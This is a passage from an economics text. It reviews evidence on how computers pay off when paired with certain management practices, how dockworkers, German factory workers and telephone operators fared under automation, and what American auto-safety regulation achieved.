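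| Pair | Only the first | Only the second | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and skills | −3.2% | −2.9% | +4.2% | 10 points |
| Computers and decentralized work | +0.2% | +0.4% | +6.6% | 6 points |
| Skills and decentralized work | −5.2% | −4.8% | +3.7% | 14 points |

The pattern resembles the factory owner's four profit figures. Neither computers nor decentralized work added more than a tiny amount without the other. Companies that had either skilled workers or decentralized work, but not both, did worse than those with neither. Spare cash can't easily explain this last result, since it should make a company with one advantage look better than a company with none.

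The shortfalls in the first row are small enough to be due to chance, although those in the third row probably are not. The survey recorded how each company organized its work at the end of the period but not earlier, so it could not show whether a company became more productive after reorganizing. Companies that were good at choosing matching practices may also have been good at other things.

Managers who know the right combination of computers and management practices may still struggle to copy it. One manufacturer that moved to computer-based production made dozens of linked changes, with several mistakes and reversals. Once the new system worked, the company painted its factory windows black to keep competitors from looking in.

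### A production function with management in it

Bloom and colleagues started from a production function, a formula for how much a firm produces from its labor, materials, machinery and computers. Each input has an exponent, which is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more of that input. In a standard formula the exponents are the same for every firm, but Bloom and colleagues let the exponent on computers rise with the quality or style of the firm's management.

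If the exponent on computers is 0.01 in one firm and 0.05 in another with a higher management score, buying 10 percent more computers raises output by about 0.1 percent in the first firm and 0.5 percent in the second. A single number, which must be estimated from the data, measures how fast the exponent rises with the score. It plays the same role as the interaction in the factory example. If it is zero, good management may still raise output, but it does not raise the return on computers.

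The formula also lowers the exponent on labor by as much as it raises the exponent on computers. Management that makes computers more valuable therefore makes additional labor less valuable at a given level of output. This is a simplifying assumption that the study does not test directly, but under the formula a complement to computers need not benefit employees.

### American owners in Britain

The first set of data comes from Britain's statistical office and covers more than 11,000 establishments, such as shops, offices and factories, from 1995 to 2003. American multinationals owned about 8 percent, other foreign or British multinationals owned 31 percent, and purely domestic firms owned the rest. The office had no data on management, so Bloom and colleagues used American ownership as a stand-in. They mainly compare American multinationals with other multinationals, because multinationals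 differ from domestic firms in many ways.

American-owned establishments had more computers per worker, but this explained little of their higher productivity. They differed more in how much they gained from computers. In industries that use computers heavily, doubling an establishment's computers was associated with 4.9 percent higher productivity under American owners and about 1.2 percent under other owners. These estimates are based on changes within the same establishments over time, so lasting differences between establishments, such as a good location, do not distort them. In other industries, American owners had no measurable advantage.

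Several other explanations fit the results poorly. Shifting profits between countries on paper, or charging higher prices for a strong brand, would raise the apparent return on materials and machinery as well, but American owners had an unusual return only on computers. If the explanation were that only excellent companies set up so far from home, multinationals from other distant countries, such as Japan, should have had a similar advantage, and they did not.

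### Before and after a takeover

American companies might also have bought British businesses that already used computers well, in which case a plain comparison would credit American management with the previous owners' work. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at establishments in the computer-heavy industries that changed hands, and compared those bought by American companies with those bought by others, before and after the sale. Because all of these establishments had attracted a buyer, the comparison removes whatever makes a business attractive to buyers in general. If American buyers had simply picked the best users of computers, the establishments they bought would have shown an advantage before the sale.

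The table gives the extra gain in productivity from doubling computers, compared with establishments bought by domestic British firms.

| Period | American buyer | Other multinational buyer |
|---|---|---|
| One to three years before the takeover | −6.7 points | −4.3 points |
| First year after | +1.9 points | −0.9 points |
| Second and third years after | +6.6 points | +1.2 points |

Only the +6.6 is clearly different from zero. The delay makes sense if the new owners needed time to reorganize the work, and the J-curve would also predict a slow start. The previous owners' figures give no sign that Americans were buying the businesses that already used computers best.

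But the takeover evidence is limited. There are only 261 observations from before the takeovers, and the margin of error around −6.7 runs from about −21 to +8, so an advantage as large as the one found afterwards could have existed before the takeovers without being detected. Many of the takeovers happened in the late 1990s, near the start of the data, so many of the establishments observed afterwards have no earlier record. The difference between American and other multinational buyers in the second and third years would also arise by chance about 7 times in 100.

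Buyers also choose which businesses to take over, so takeovers are not random. American buyers tended to choose larger establishments than other multinationals did. Bloom and colleagues raise the possibility that American buyers also looked for badly run businesses they expected to turn around. If so, the gain would be real for those businesses but smaller for a typical one. A takeover can also bring new suppliers and products along with new managers, and the British data can't separate their effects.

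### Scoring managers by telephone

Bloom and colleagues measured management directly with a telephone survey of about 4,000 firms in Europe, the United States and Asia in the summer of 2006. Interviewers asked open questions, such as how the firm promoted its employees, and kept asking for examples until they could score the answer from 1 to 5. They did not tell managers about the scoring, which made it harder for managers to give the answers they thought would look best.

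Bloom and colleagues focused on the four of the survey's 18 questions that covered people management. A firm scored highly if it worked hard to recruit talented people, promoted employees for ability and effort instead of length of service, paid more for better work, and dealt firmly with poor performers, including by dismissing them. On average, American firms scored more than half a standard deviation above firms in other countries, and their European subsidiaries also scored well.

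American banks in the 1980s show why such practices might matter for computers. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers. Staff with personal computers could sell mortgages and insurance on the branch floor, which had been the branch manager's job, and regional managers could monitor branches from a distance. To benefit from this technology, a bank had to cut many of its branch managers and change who it employed, what they did and how it rewarded them.

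Bloom and colleagues matched management scores to accounts and computer data for 720 firms in seven European countries. Computers were associated with larger productivity gains at firms with higher people-management scores. Once the estimates accounted for this, the extra return on computers in American-owned firms fell by more than half, and the remainder was not clearly different from zero. The productivity gains associated with computers did not vary in the same way with scores for shop-floor methods, targets and monitoring.

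The sample is small for this purpose, and the margin of error around the remaining American advantage includes the original figure. The survey also scored each firm only once, in 2006, while the company accounts went back to 1999. The data therefore show that firms with certain practices got more from computers, but not what happens when a firm adopts those practices.

### Half of the gap

Bloom and colleagues make a rough estimate for the whole economy. Doubling computers raised productivity by 3.7 percentage points more under American owners than under others. Computers per hour worked were growing by about 22 percent a year on both continents, so American-managed businesses would have gained about 0.8 points a year on the rest. Industries that use computers heavily employ about half of all workers, which reduces the gain to about 0.4 points for the economy. The actual gap in growth after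 1995 was at least 0.8 points, so they attribute about half of it to the higher American return on computers.

This calculation applies an estimate from American-owned businesses in Britain to the whole American economy, and it assumes the estimate measures cause and effect. It also covers only the gap after 1995. Before then, Europe grew one point faster than the United States, so the total swing was 1.8 points, and 0.4 is less than a quarter of that.

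In 1947, a productivity mission under the Marshall Plan, the postwar American aid program, named efficient management as the main American advantage. According to Bloom and colleagues, this old difference became much more valuable when computer prices began to fall faster in 1995. By the same reasoning, the advantage could shrink again, since the fall in prices appears to have slowed after 2005.

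Institutions are relevant here as a possible influence on management practices. Countries whose laws made it easier to hire and fire tended to have higher people-management scores (a correlation of 0.71). More graduates and stronger competition were also associated with better scores. But labor law alone doesn't determine management practices. American subsidiaries in Europe kept their distinctive practices under European law, and firms in Germany scored highly despite strict employment rules and works councils, the elected staff bodies that employers must consult. Bloom and colleagues found that accounting for union strength did not change their results on computers and management.

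### Contrary evidence from Canada

A larger study, *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* (Dostie and Jayaraman, 2010), found little sign that information technology and reorganization complement each other. It used a national survey that followed 6,542 Canadian workplaces between 1999 and 2004. Each year the survey asked about eight kinds of reorganization, including decentralization, outsourcing and cutting layers of management.

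In a simple comparison between workplaces, employees who used computers appeared to be 37 to 47 percent more productive than those who did not. The difference disappeared when Dostie and Jayaraman followed each workplace over time, most likely because workplaces that were already productive had bought more computers. Reorganizing while adding computers made no clear difference either, with the partial exception of cutting layers of management. In separate analyses of ten industries, greater computer use was associated with higher productivity only in transportation.

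These results cast some doubt on the findings of Bresnahan and colleagues, whose evidence also comes mainly from differences between companies. They cast less doubt on the British study, which also followed establishments over time. The Canadian estimates relate changes in productivity to reorganizations in the same year, and Dostie and Jayaraman acknowledge that they may capture only short-run effects. If the benefits take two or three years to appear, as they did after the American takeovers, this method would largely miss them. The survey also covered reorganizations, so it does not test firmer practices on hiring, promotion and dismissal.

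Brynjolfsson, Jin and Steffen (2024) still say it is very hard to measure what technology a firm has, let alone how much it adds to productivity, partly because computers depend on complementary equipment and skills. Erik Brynjolfsson was also an author of the early survey of American companies.

### Who the complement helps

In the Pakistani soccer-ball factories, the missing complement was a payment that protected workers from losing money. In the company data, it was mostly a set of firmer practices for choosing, promoting and dismissing workers. Bloom and colleagues claim only that the higher-scoring practices work well with computers, not that they are better. Under these practices, an employee who performs well might earn more and rise faster, while a weaker employee, or a long-serving one with average results, would have less security. A law that makes dismissal difficult protects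 those less secure employees, but if Bloom and colleagues are right, it may also reduce what the firm gains from its computers. A government therefore can't assume that the institutions that raise productivity will also protect workers.

Skilled workers also gained. In the two decades before these studies began, pay in the United States had become more unequal. Among men in their prime working years, those at the 75th percentile of pay went from earning about 1.75 times as much as those at the 25th to about 2.25 times as much. Economists suspected that computers were a cause. Bresnahan and colleagues found that companies that combined computers with reorganized work and new products employed more skilled workers, and that computers had a larger effect on the demand for labor when companies also reorganized.

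Early billing software would send customers bills for $0.00, which most clerks would have known not to do. Companies improved the software and let a clerk override it, so the routine work needed fewer people. The software also accumulated a payment history for every customer, and some credit card companies hired people with business degrees and doctorates to decide how to use it.

The company survey supports parts of this account. Firms with more computers than others in their industry employed relatively more professionals and managers and fewer unskilled manual workers. They also trained more of their workers and paid more attention to education when hiring, even compared with firms whose workers were equally skilled. But they did not clearly employ a smaller share of clerks, although computers should have replaced people most directly in routine clerical work.

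Skills may also have been part of the American advantage. Bloom and colleagues found that firms with more graduates were more productive and that American firms employed more graduates. But graduates did not clearly raise the return on computers, and the link between people management and computers weakened but remained when they controlled for graduates.

Company data can show that a firm now employs more graduates and fewer unskilled workers, but not what happened to the people who left. The branch managers American banks dismissed may have found equally good jobs elsewhere or taken large pay cuts, and the banks' productivity would look the same either way.

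## Worker records from docks and automated plants

The earlier factory example assumed that displaced workers lost 12. Economists have looked for such losses in real cases using censuses and social security records, which show whether workers who left a company found another job, became unemployed or retired. They have traced British dockworkers after the introduction of containers, German factory workers after robots, and American telephone operators after dial telephones. These studies also give some idea of whether unions, job guarantees and staff councils reduced the losses or passed them on to other people.

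### Three bargains on the docks

In the 1950s, dockworkers' leaders could see that machines would eliminate many of their members' jobs. On the American West Coast, the union accepted mechanization in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), giving up limits on sling loads, rules that made men handle the same cargo more than once, and minimum gang sizes. In return, employers paid $5 million a year into a fund. The union called $3 million of this the men's "share of the machine", and that portion went toward early retirement, cash payments and death benefits. The other $2 million a year, or $11 million over five and a half years, bought out the old work rules. Men who joined the registered workforce later had no claim on the buyout money, although the old rules would have made work for them too.

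The deal also guaranteed longshoremen a 35-hour week, but they hardly needed it at first. The port of San Francisco boomed in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the fund had $13 million left in 1966. The union voted to pay a $1,200 bonus to each of the 10,000 full-time longshoremen, and the next contract dropped the guarantee. The men seem to have needed it soon afterward, because by 1971, when containers were taking over foreign trade, the union was again demanding a full week's work or pay.

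The East Coast union fought automation harder and won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours to containers. *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (Levinson, 2012) reports that in 2005 a tax on containers was still paying for some New York longshoremen whose work had supposedly disappeared decades earlier, so cargo owners bore part of the cost.

Britain protected dockers' jobs through the National Dock Labour Scheme, which began in 1947 as a register of dockers with a guaranteed minimum weekly wage (El-Sahli and Upward 2017, *Off the Waterfront*). From 1967 the scheme gave registered dockers permanent jobs and kept everyone else out of dock work in the ports it covered. Dockers at Tilbury, near London, then refused to handle container ships for more than two years. A 1972 agreement ruled out compulsory redundancy and allowed dockers whose employer went out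 of business to take a job with another. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the scheme in July 1989. By 1992 employers had made more than 7,200 dockers redundant, and some ports had dismissed their entire registered workforce.

### British dockers over forty years

El-Sahli and Upward followed a sample of about 1 percent of the population of England and Wales, whose census records the statistical office links every ten years. They compared the 397 men in the sample who were dockers in 1971 with manual workers outside transport who were similar that year in age, skill, education and region.

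In 1991 the dockers were 17 percentage points less likely to have a job than manual workers in general, but they were also older and less skilled. Compared with similar men, they were only about one point less likely to have a job. The table gives the differences between dockers and similar men in percentage points.

| Group in 1971 | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dockers | +6.8 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.2 |
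| Other men in the port industry | +0.6 | −2.5 | −3.7 | −7.4 |
| Men in other industries in port districts | −0.7 | +0.1 | −1.4 | −0.7 |

Only +6.8, −7.4 and −1.4 are clearly different from zero. While the guarantee lasted, dockers were more likely to have a job than similar men, and much less likely to have changed occupation. After it ended, many had to change occupation, but they were about as likely to be in work as the comparison group. El-Sahli and Upward conclude that the scheme reduced the long-term harm to these men rather than only delaying it.

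Doing no worse than similar men was a low standard, however, because jobs for unskilled men became scarce in Britain in the 1980s. The share of the comparison group in work fell from 67 percent in 1981 to 41 percent in 1991, partly because the men were getting older. The average docker was 43 in 1971 and about 61 when the scheme ended. The guarantee had covered most of his remaining career, which may be why abolishing it did so little measurable damage. Only 272 of the dockers were still in the sample in 1991, and the margin of error around the −1.1 estimate runs from about −8 to +5.

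The census doesn't record pay, which is probably the biggest gap in the evidence. In the mid-1960s a full-time docker earned about 30 percent more than the average British man, so a docker who moved to an ordinary unskilled job could have lost a lot of income without appearing any worse off in this study.

The study also can't isolate the effect of the guarantee, since it compares dockers with men in other trades and not with dockers who lacked one. The closest comparison is with other port workers, who worked in the same industry without the guarantee. By 2011 they were less likely to be working than similar men, mainly because more had retired. But they did different jobs from the dockers, and their lower employment became clear only forty years later. El-Sahli and Upward also cite a study of British miners, whose industry collapsed in the 1980s. Only a third of the men who were miners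 in 1981 had jobs ten years later, compared with half of other men their age. Dockers avoided such a gap, although London and Liverpool probably also offered more alternative work than mining towns did.

### The jobs that moved

The number of dockers fell by almost half between 1971 and 1981, even though employers could not dismiss them. Some took voluntary severance or retired, and employers hired very few new men. Of the 36 manual occupations that El-Sahli and Upward compared, dock work had the lowest rate of new entrants. Much of the reduction therefore fell on men who would otherwise have become dockers, and who cannot be identified from any records.

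Traffic also moved to other ports. All the London docks except Tilbury closed between 1967 and 1983. In 1967 Felixstowe, a small port outside the scheme, had about 130 dockers, while London had more than 13,000. Within a few years Felixstowe became Britain's largest container port. The scheme probably encouraged this, because a shipping company could avoid registered labor by going to Felixstowe. But London would have lost much of the trade anyway, because its docks were hard for large ships to reach and had poor road and rail connections.

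East London's port districts lost about 150,000 jobs between 1966 and 1976, around a fifth of the total. In 1961 the share of adults in work was about the same in port districts as elsewhere in England and Wales. Relative to 1961, port districts were 4.3 percentage points behind by 1991 and still 4.1 points behind in 2011, while the country as a whole gained trade from containers.

These lasting losses are hard to reconcile with the small differences in the table for men who already worked in port districts in 1971. The losses may have fallen mainly on people who came later, such as school-leavers looking for a first job, whom El-Sahli and Upward did not follow. Port districts may also have had more of the industries that were declining for other reasons. Unemployment was already rising faster there between 1961 and 1971, so containers may not account for the whole gap.

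### Robots and works councils in Germany

Researchers can test the effect of an institution more closely in German factories, because some have a works council and others in the same industry do not. Workers may elect a council in any plant with at least five permanent employees. The council can block a dismissal unless a labor court overrules it, and it shares decisions with management on matters such as working hours. It can't negotiate wages directly, but it can influence which pay grade a worker is in. About 41 percent of German workers had a council in 2015.

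Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, studied plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They used social security records to follow 17,721 production workers who had already been at their plants for at least two years. About half worked in plants that bought robots, and the researchers paired each one with a similar worker in a plant that did not.

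Councils exist only where workers ask for one, and these plants tend to be larger, more productive and better paid. Findeisen and colleagues therefore paired workers only if both had a council or neither did. They estimated the effect of robots separately in plants with and without councils, then took the difference. If workers in council plants always stay longer, this cancels out because it is true of both workers in a pair. The researchers also checked that the paired workers' careers had been similar before the robots arrived, and that the results held after they allowed for plant size and other investments made at the same time. But if plants with councils also tend to have managers who introduce robots more carefully, the method will wrongly attribute the effect of that care to the councils.

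On average, about 12 percent of production workers had left their original plant after three years. In plants with councils, robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay. In plants without councils, robots had no such effect, and workers' chances of having a job anywhere fell by about 1 percentage point.

Councils helped older workers most. Robots reduced the employment of workers aged 55 and over by about 3 points in plants without councils, and councils prevented most of this. Younger workers who left usually found another job easily. Councils made no difference to average wages, but they kept wages in routine manual jobs about 3.5 percent higher, by preventing cuts rather than winning raises. The estimated wage effect for older workers is also positive but less precise.

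The effect of councils on retention was largest where workers were easiest to replace and disappeared where labor was scarce. Employers facing a shortage already had a strong reason to keep people, so plants with and without councils kept similar shares of their workers.

Councils don't seem to have discouraged robots. Plants with and without councils were about equally likely to buy robots and installed similar numbers per worker. But plants with councils chose more of the large, fenced-off machines that tend to be more productive. They also trained a larger share of their workers. The gap was about 5 percentage points before the robots arrived, nearly 15 while they were being introduced, and about 7 afterwards.

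Output per worker, measured by value added, was about 12 percent higher in plants with councils before the robots arrived and about 30 percent higher afterwards. The task model would predict this. A council makes the employer bear some of the cost of displacing workers, so the employer should reject so-so automation, which displaces people for little gain, and invest only in robots that raise output substantially. But Findeisen and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, not causal. The comparisons cover only about 200 plants, and the 12 percent estimate is so imprecise that the gap might have been as large before the robots as after.

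### The people who were not hired

Plants with councils also hired significantly fewer new workers around the time they bought robots, but their total employment changed by about as much as in other plants. So they kept more of their existing staff.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found the same pattern across 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. They used each district's mix of industries to predict how many robots it would get, and used robot purchases in other rich countries to filter out changes peculiar to Germany. Each additional robot meant about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about 2 more service jobs, so total employment hardly changed. However, neither job figure is clearly different from zero by the stricter of their two measures of uncertainty.

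Just over half of the lost manufacturing jobs would have gone to people who had not yet started work in 1994. Workers already in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their original plant, and about three-quarters of this increase came from people who moved to a different occupation there, usually a better one. Those who had to leave their plant had significant earnings losses.

Young people in the districts with more robots were more likely to start work in services and to go to university, and less likely to enter apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think they may have been better off in the long term. A graduate in an office may well earn more than a machine operator, but the study did not follow young people for long enough to show whether they were better off.

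Young people seem to have lost less where unions were strong, which suggests that unions did not protect their members at young people's expense. Manufacturing employment fell about a third as much in districts with strong unions as in those with weak ones, and the loss of jobs for new entrants was also about a third as large. These estimates are imprecise, and the two groups of districts may differ in other ways.

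### American workers with less protection

Robots did more damage in the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, used much the same method for 1990 to 2007. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the local share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and local wages by 0.77 percent. After allowing for benefits to the rest of the country, such as cheaper goods, they estimate that the national share of people in work fell by 0.2 points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages fell by 0.42 percent. The areas most exposed to robots had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, so an older decline is unlikely to explain the losses.

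In Germany, the gain in service jobs offset the loss in manufacturing, but in the United States, shops, builders and personal services lost jobs too. The difference may be due to stronger protection for German workers or to Germany's large car exports. Dauth and colleagues found that the gain in service jobs came mainly from robots in car factories, where higher productivity could win customers abroad. It is hard to tell these explanations apart with only two countries.

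The telephone system is a clearer example of what happens when workers have little protection. In 1920 telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. By the early 1920s company unions had replaced the operators' independent unions. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, the dominant telephone company, switched from operators to dial equipment, city by city, in exchanges serving more than half of the network.

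Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched at different times. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar factory town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Because women changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual operators by matching census records to family trees on a genealogy website. They then compared the operators with other working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighborhoods.

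Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were less likely to be working, especially if they were older, and those who did work tended to be in lower-paying occupations. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a 1933 government survey of 78 displaced operators. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, but many had spent time unemployed and now earned less.

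The young women who came after them did much better. They were as likely to work as young women had been before, but as typists, secretaries or waitresses. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Wage records from the period are limited, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's pay fell overall.

So the existing operators bore most of the loss in America, while in Germany much of it fell on people who had not yet started work. The difference in protection could explain this, but so could the difference in technology. A car plant with robots still has other work for its staff, whereas dial equipment eliminated almost all of a local operator's work. AT&T found other work for some operators, but a works council could not have kept most of them at the switchboard.

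### Removing harm and moving it

The German councils probably shifted more harm onto would-be hires than they prevented. If a plant employs the same number of people with or without a council, each worker it keeps takes roughly the place of someone it would have hired. But this shift can reduce the total loss, because an older worker who loses a factory job often doesn't find another, while a young person who isn't hired there can train for something else. This is supported by the telephone records, where young women adapted without protection. Training also prevents some of the harm if it makes existing workers more productive, though the evidence for this is weaker.

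Newcomers can make up for the lost jobs only if other employers are hiring. In American cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, and where the Great Depression had reduced demand, Feigenbaum and Gross found that the loss of operators' jobs tended to outweigh the growth of other work for young women. British port districts may be similar. Dockers there kept their jobs for nearly twenty years, but the job guarantee did not bring in new employers, and a teenager leaving school in East London in 1980 could not easily take a job in Felixstowe, about 70 miles away.

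Some of the harm came later. The 1960 West Coast agreement covered loading and unloading but not the clerical and repair work that containers later allowed companies to move inland. According to Levinson, the union has been fighting over that work ever since. In 2012 a strike by a few hundred clerks in Southern California disrupted about $1 billion of trade a day, and thousands of dockworkers refused to cross the picket lines.

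## Accident and pollution records for cars and power plants

Worker records leave out bystanders harmed by a technology, but governments count them in crash reports and death certificates. The American count of road deaths goes back to 1900, when motor vehicles killed 36 people, so researchers can compare it with changes in the rules over more than a century.

### How rules for cars arrived

Britain regulated self-propelled vehicles before it had any cars. The Locomotive Act of 1865, aimed at heavy steam engines that hauled loads on public roads, limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each needed a crew of three, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag in 1878, but someone still had to walk in front, and these rules also applied to the first cars. Few people would buy a car limited to walking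 pace. By the time Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896 and allowed them 14 miles an hour, French and German makers had a lead of several years.

Opponents of new rules, including rules for AI, often cite the red flag law. It held cars back for ten years at most, from Benz's patent in 1886 to 1896, and by the 1930s Britain made more cars than any other European country. The law was a poor safeguard because it removed the danger by removing most of the benefit, whereas the guard in the earlier factory example reduced the owner's gain of 20 by only 4.

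American states and Congress regulated cars piecemeal. Connecticut set speed limits for cars in 1901, and Massachusetts and Missouri began to require licenses in 1903. Congress started paying for rural roads in 1916, and a model traffic code for the states followed in 1926. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927, but no other state did so until New York in 1956.

Car design was left to manufacturers until the 1960s. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, officials had long believed that safety was the states' job and that drivers could learn to drive safely. On September 9, 1966, with yearly road deaths near 50,000, President Lyndon Johnson signed two laws that let the federal government set standards for vehicles and highways. According to *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, from the Centers for Disease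 Control and Prevention, cars then got energy-absorbing steering wheels, shatter-resistant windshields, head rests and seat belts, and roads got guardrails, better lighting and signposts that broke away when hit. California introduced exhaust rules in 1966, and a national law in 1970 required cuts of about 90 percent in the main pollutants from new cars.

This order fits the reverse-causation view fairly well. Millions of people had to own cars before many voters cared about steering wheels.

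### What the 1966 laws can take credit for

The usual measure is deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled, about the distance 9,000 American vehicles cover in a year. The figures below come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), except the estimate for 2025, which comes from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that grew out of the 1966 laws.

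| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1925 | 20,771 | 16.98 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1997 | 42,013 | 1.65 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The CDC, using National Safety Council figures, gives 18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled for 1925, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives the latest rate, 1.02 for the first half of 2026, although rates usually rise in the second half.

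Nearly three-quarters of the fall in the rate since 1925 came before 1966, partly because the rate started so high. In percentage terms, which give a fairer comparison, the rate fell by an average of 2.7 percent a year from 1925 to 1966 and 2.6 percent a year from 1966 to 2024. These averages alone show no sign of an effect from the legislation Congress passed in 1966.

The number of lives the laws appear to have saved depends on what we assume would have happened without them. The table gives that number under three assumptions for 1973, the last year before the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and for 2024. A negative number means more people died than the assumption predicts.

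| Assumed death rate without the laws | Deaths avoided in 1973 | Deaths avoided in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the 1966 level | 17,100 | 141,900 |
| Falls 2.7% a year from 1966, the average pace since 1925 | 4,500 | −2,500 |
| Falls 3.4% a year from 1961, the average pace from 1925 to 1961 | −12,300 | −20,700 |

The result changes sign because the rate rose between 1961 and 1966. If that rise was temporary, the laws are credited with a recovery that would have happened anyway. If it was the start of a lasting change, even the first row's estimate could be too low for 1973. None of the assumptions is reliable over 58 years. The earlier gains came from improvements such as better roads and brakes, and might have stopped without new rules.

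The timing of the laws also makes any break in the death rate harder to see. The first federal vehicle standards took effect in 1968 and applied only to new cars, so they took a decade or more to reach most cars on the road. The death rate did fall by about 5 percent a year between 1966 and 1976, almost twice the earlier pace. But the interstate highways, which have no crossing traffic, mostly opened between 1956 and 1976, and the magazine *Governing* credits them with much of the decline. The National Academies' *Achieving Traffic Safety Goals in the United States* lists drinking habits, congestion, medical care and recessions as other factors that change the rate.

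Engineers can avoid the baseline problem by estimating how much each device reduces the risk of death in a crash, then counting the crashes. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. NHTSA had earlier estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 27,621 lives in 2012. Without it, about 61,400 people would have died that year, and the death rate would have been about 2.1 per 100 million vehicle miles instead of 1.14. That is still more than 60 percent below the 1966 rate, so by the regulator's own figures much of the fall had other causes. The 2012 estimate also covers devices whether or not a law required them, and the same method attributes 115 lives saved in 1960, before the federal standards, to lap belts and similar devices.

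The early standards also lacked a complement, laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Federal law required belts in new cars from 1968, but only about 11 percent of Americans wore them in 1981. Use reached 68 percent by 1997, after states began fining people who did not wear them. GAO, Congress's auditor, found no important safety gain in cars from model years 1971 to 1973 over the models just before them, although the new standards for those years cost about $850 million.

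### Peltzman's objection

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", a line that opens a chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Peltzman argued that people who feel safer in their cars take more risks. Suppose a device cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20 percent, and drivers respond by going faster, causing 25 percent more crashes. The same number of drivers die, because 1.25 times 0.8 is 1. But 25 percent more pedestrians are hit, and the device doesn't protect them. Peltzman thought the American record fit this pattern, with regulation saving some drivers and passengers but leading to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

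That conclusion relied on projecting deaths forward from the years before the laws, so it has the same weakness as the table above. The idea behind it is still reasonable. During the pandemic, Americans drove 11 percent fewer miles in 2020 than in 2019, but 7 percent more of them died on the roads. Cars and laws had hardly changed in a year, so behavior must explain much of the increase.

Seat-belt laws allow a better test, because states passed them in different years. "Primary" laws let the police stop a car just because someone is unbelted. Under "secondary" laws, they can issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by much less than NHTSA assumed, and found no significant sign that drivers offset the benefit by driving less carefully.

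Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended the data from 1997 to 2019, which brought in 21 states that had moved from secondary to primary laws. In the main estimates, primary laws cut the death rate among people in vehicles by about 5 percent in the year they took effect and by nearly 9 percent four or more years later. Deaths had not been trending differently in the states that passed these laws before they did so. Secondary laws had weaker effects, which disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

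If Peltzman was right about pedestrians, more of them should have died after seat-belt laws took effect. Anderson and colleagues found no clear change in pedestrian and cyclist deaths in their main estimates. But when they gave populous states more weight, these deaths rose in three of four versions of the estimate after a state moved from a secondary to a primary law. Drivers may therefore offset part of the laws' benefit in some places, but the evidence is against a complete offset.

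Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, still think the objection matters. They point out that studies of crash tests and police reports find that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while comparisons between states find about 10 percent. They think the high figures are inflated because police reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash, and because careful drivers are more likely to buckle up.

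Arithmetic explains some of this gap. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45 percent and a law raises belt use from 30 to 50 percent of people, total deaths fall by about 10 percent, even if no one drives differently. Maheshri and Winston note that belt use rose from about 70 to 92 percent between 2000 and 2023 while deaths fell only 2 percent. But Americans drove 18 percent more miles in 2023 than in 2000, and the death rate per mile fell by about 18 percent. Their argument about the laws' drawbacks is stronger. In a 1984 Gallup poll, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed belt laws, and an estimate that counts only lives saved ignores what those people disliked about wearing a belt.

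Private institutions can also act as safeguards. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began publishing crash ratings in 1995 to push carmakers beyond federal standards. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates the benefit, which IIHS puts at nearly 50,000 lives. That estimate comes from the institute that runs the program, and buyers might have learned to want safer cars without the ratings. The federal government later adopted roof standards similar to the institute's, and the institute then dropped its own roof test.

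### Similar countries, different death rates

Comparing countries avoids some of the problems with the American series, because drivers in all rich countries could buy belts, airbags and better brakes, and all faced rising oil prices in the 1970s. In *Traffic Fatality Reductions*, Evans compared the United States with 25 other countries by measuring each country's deaths in 2011 against those in its own worst year.

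| Country | Worst year | Deaths that year | Deaths in 2011 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1972 | 54,589 | 32,367 | 41% |
| Australia | 1970 | 3,798 | 1,275 | 66% |
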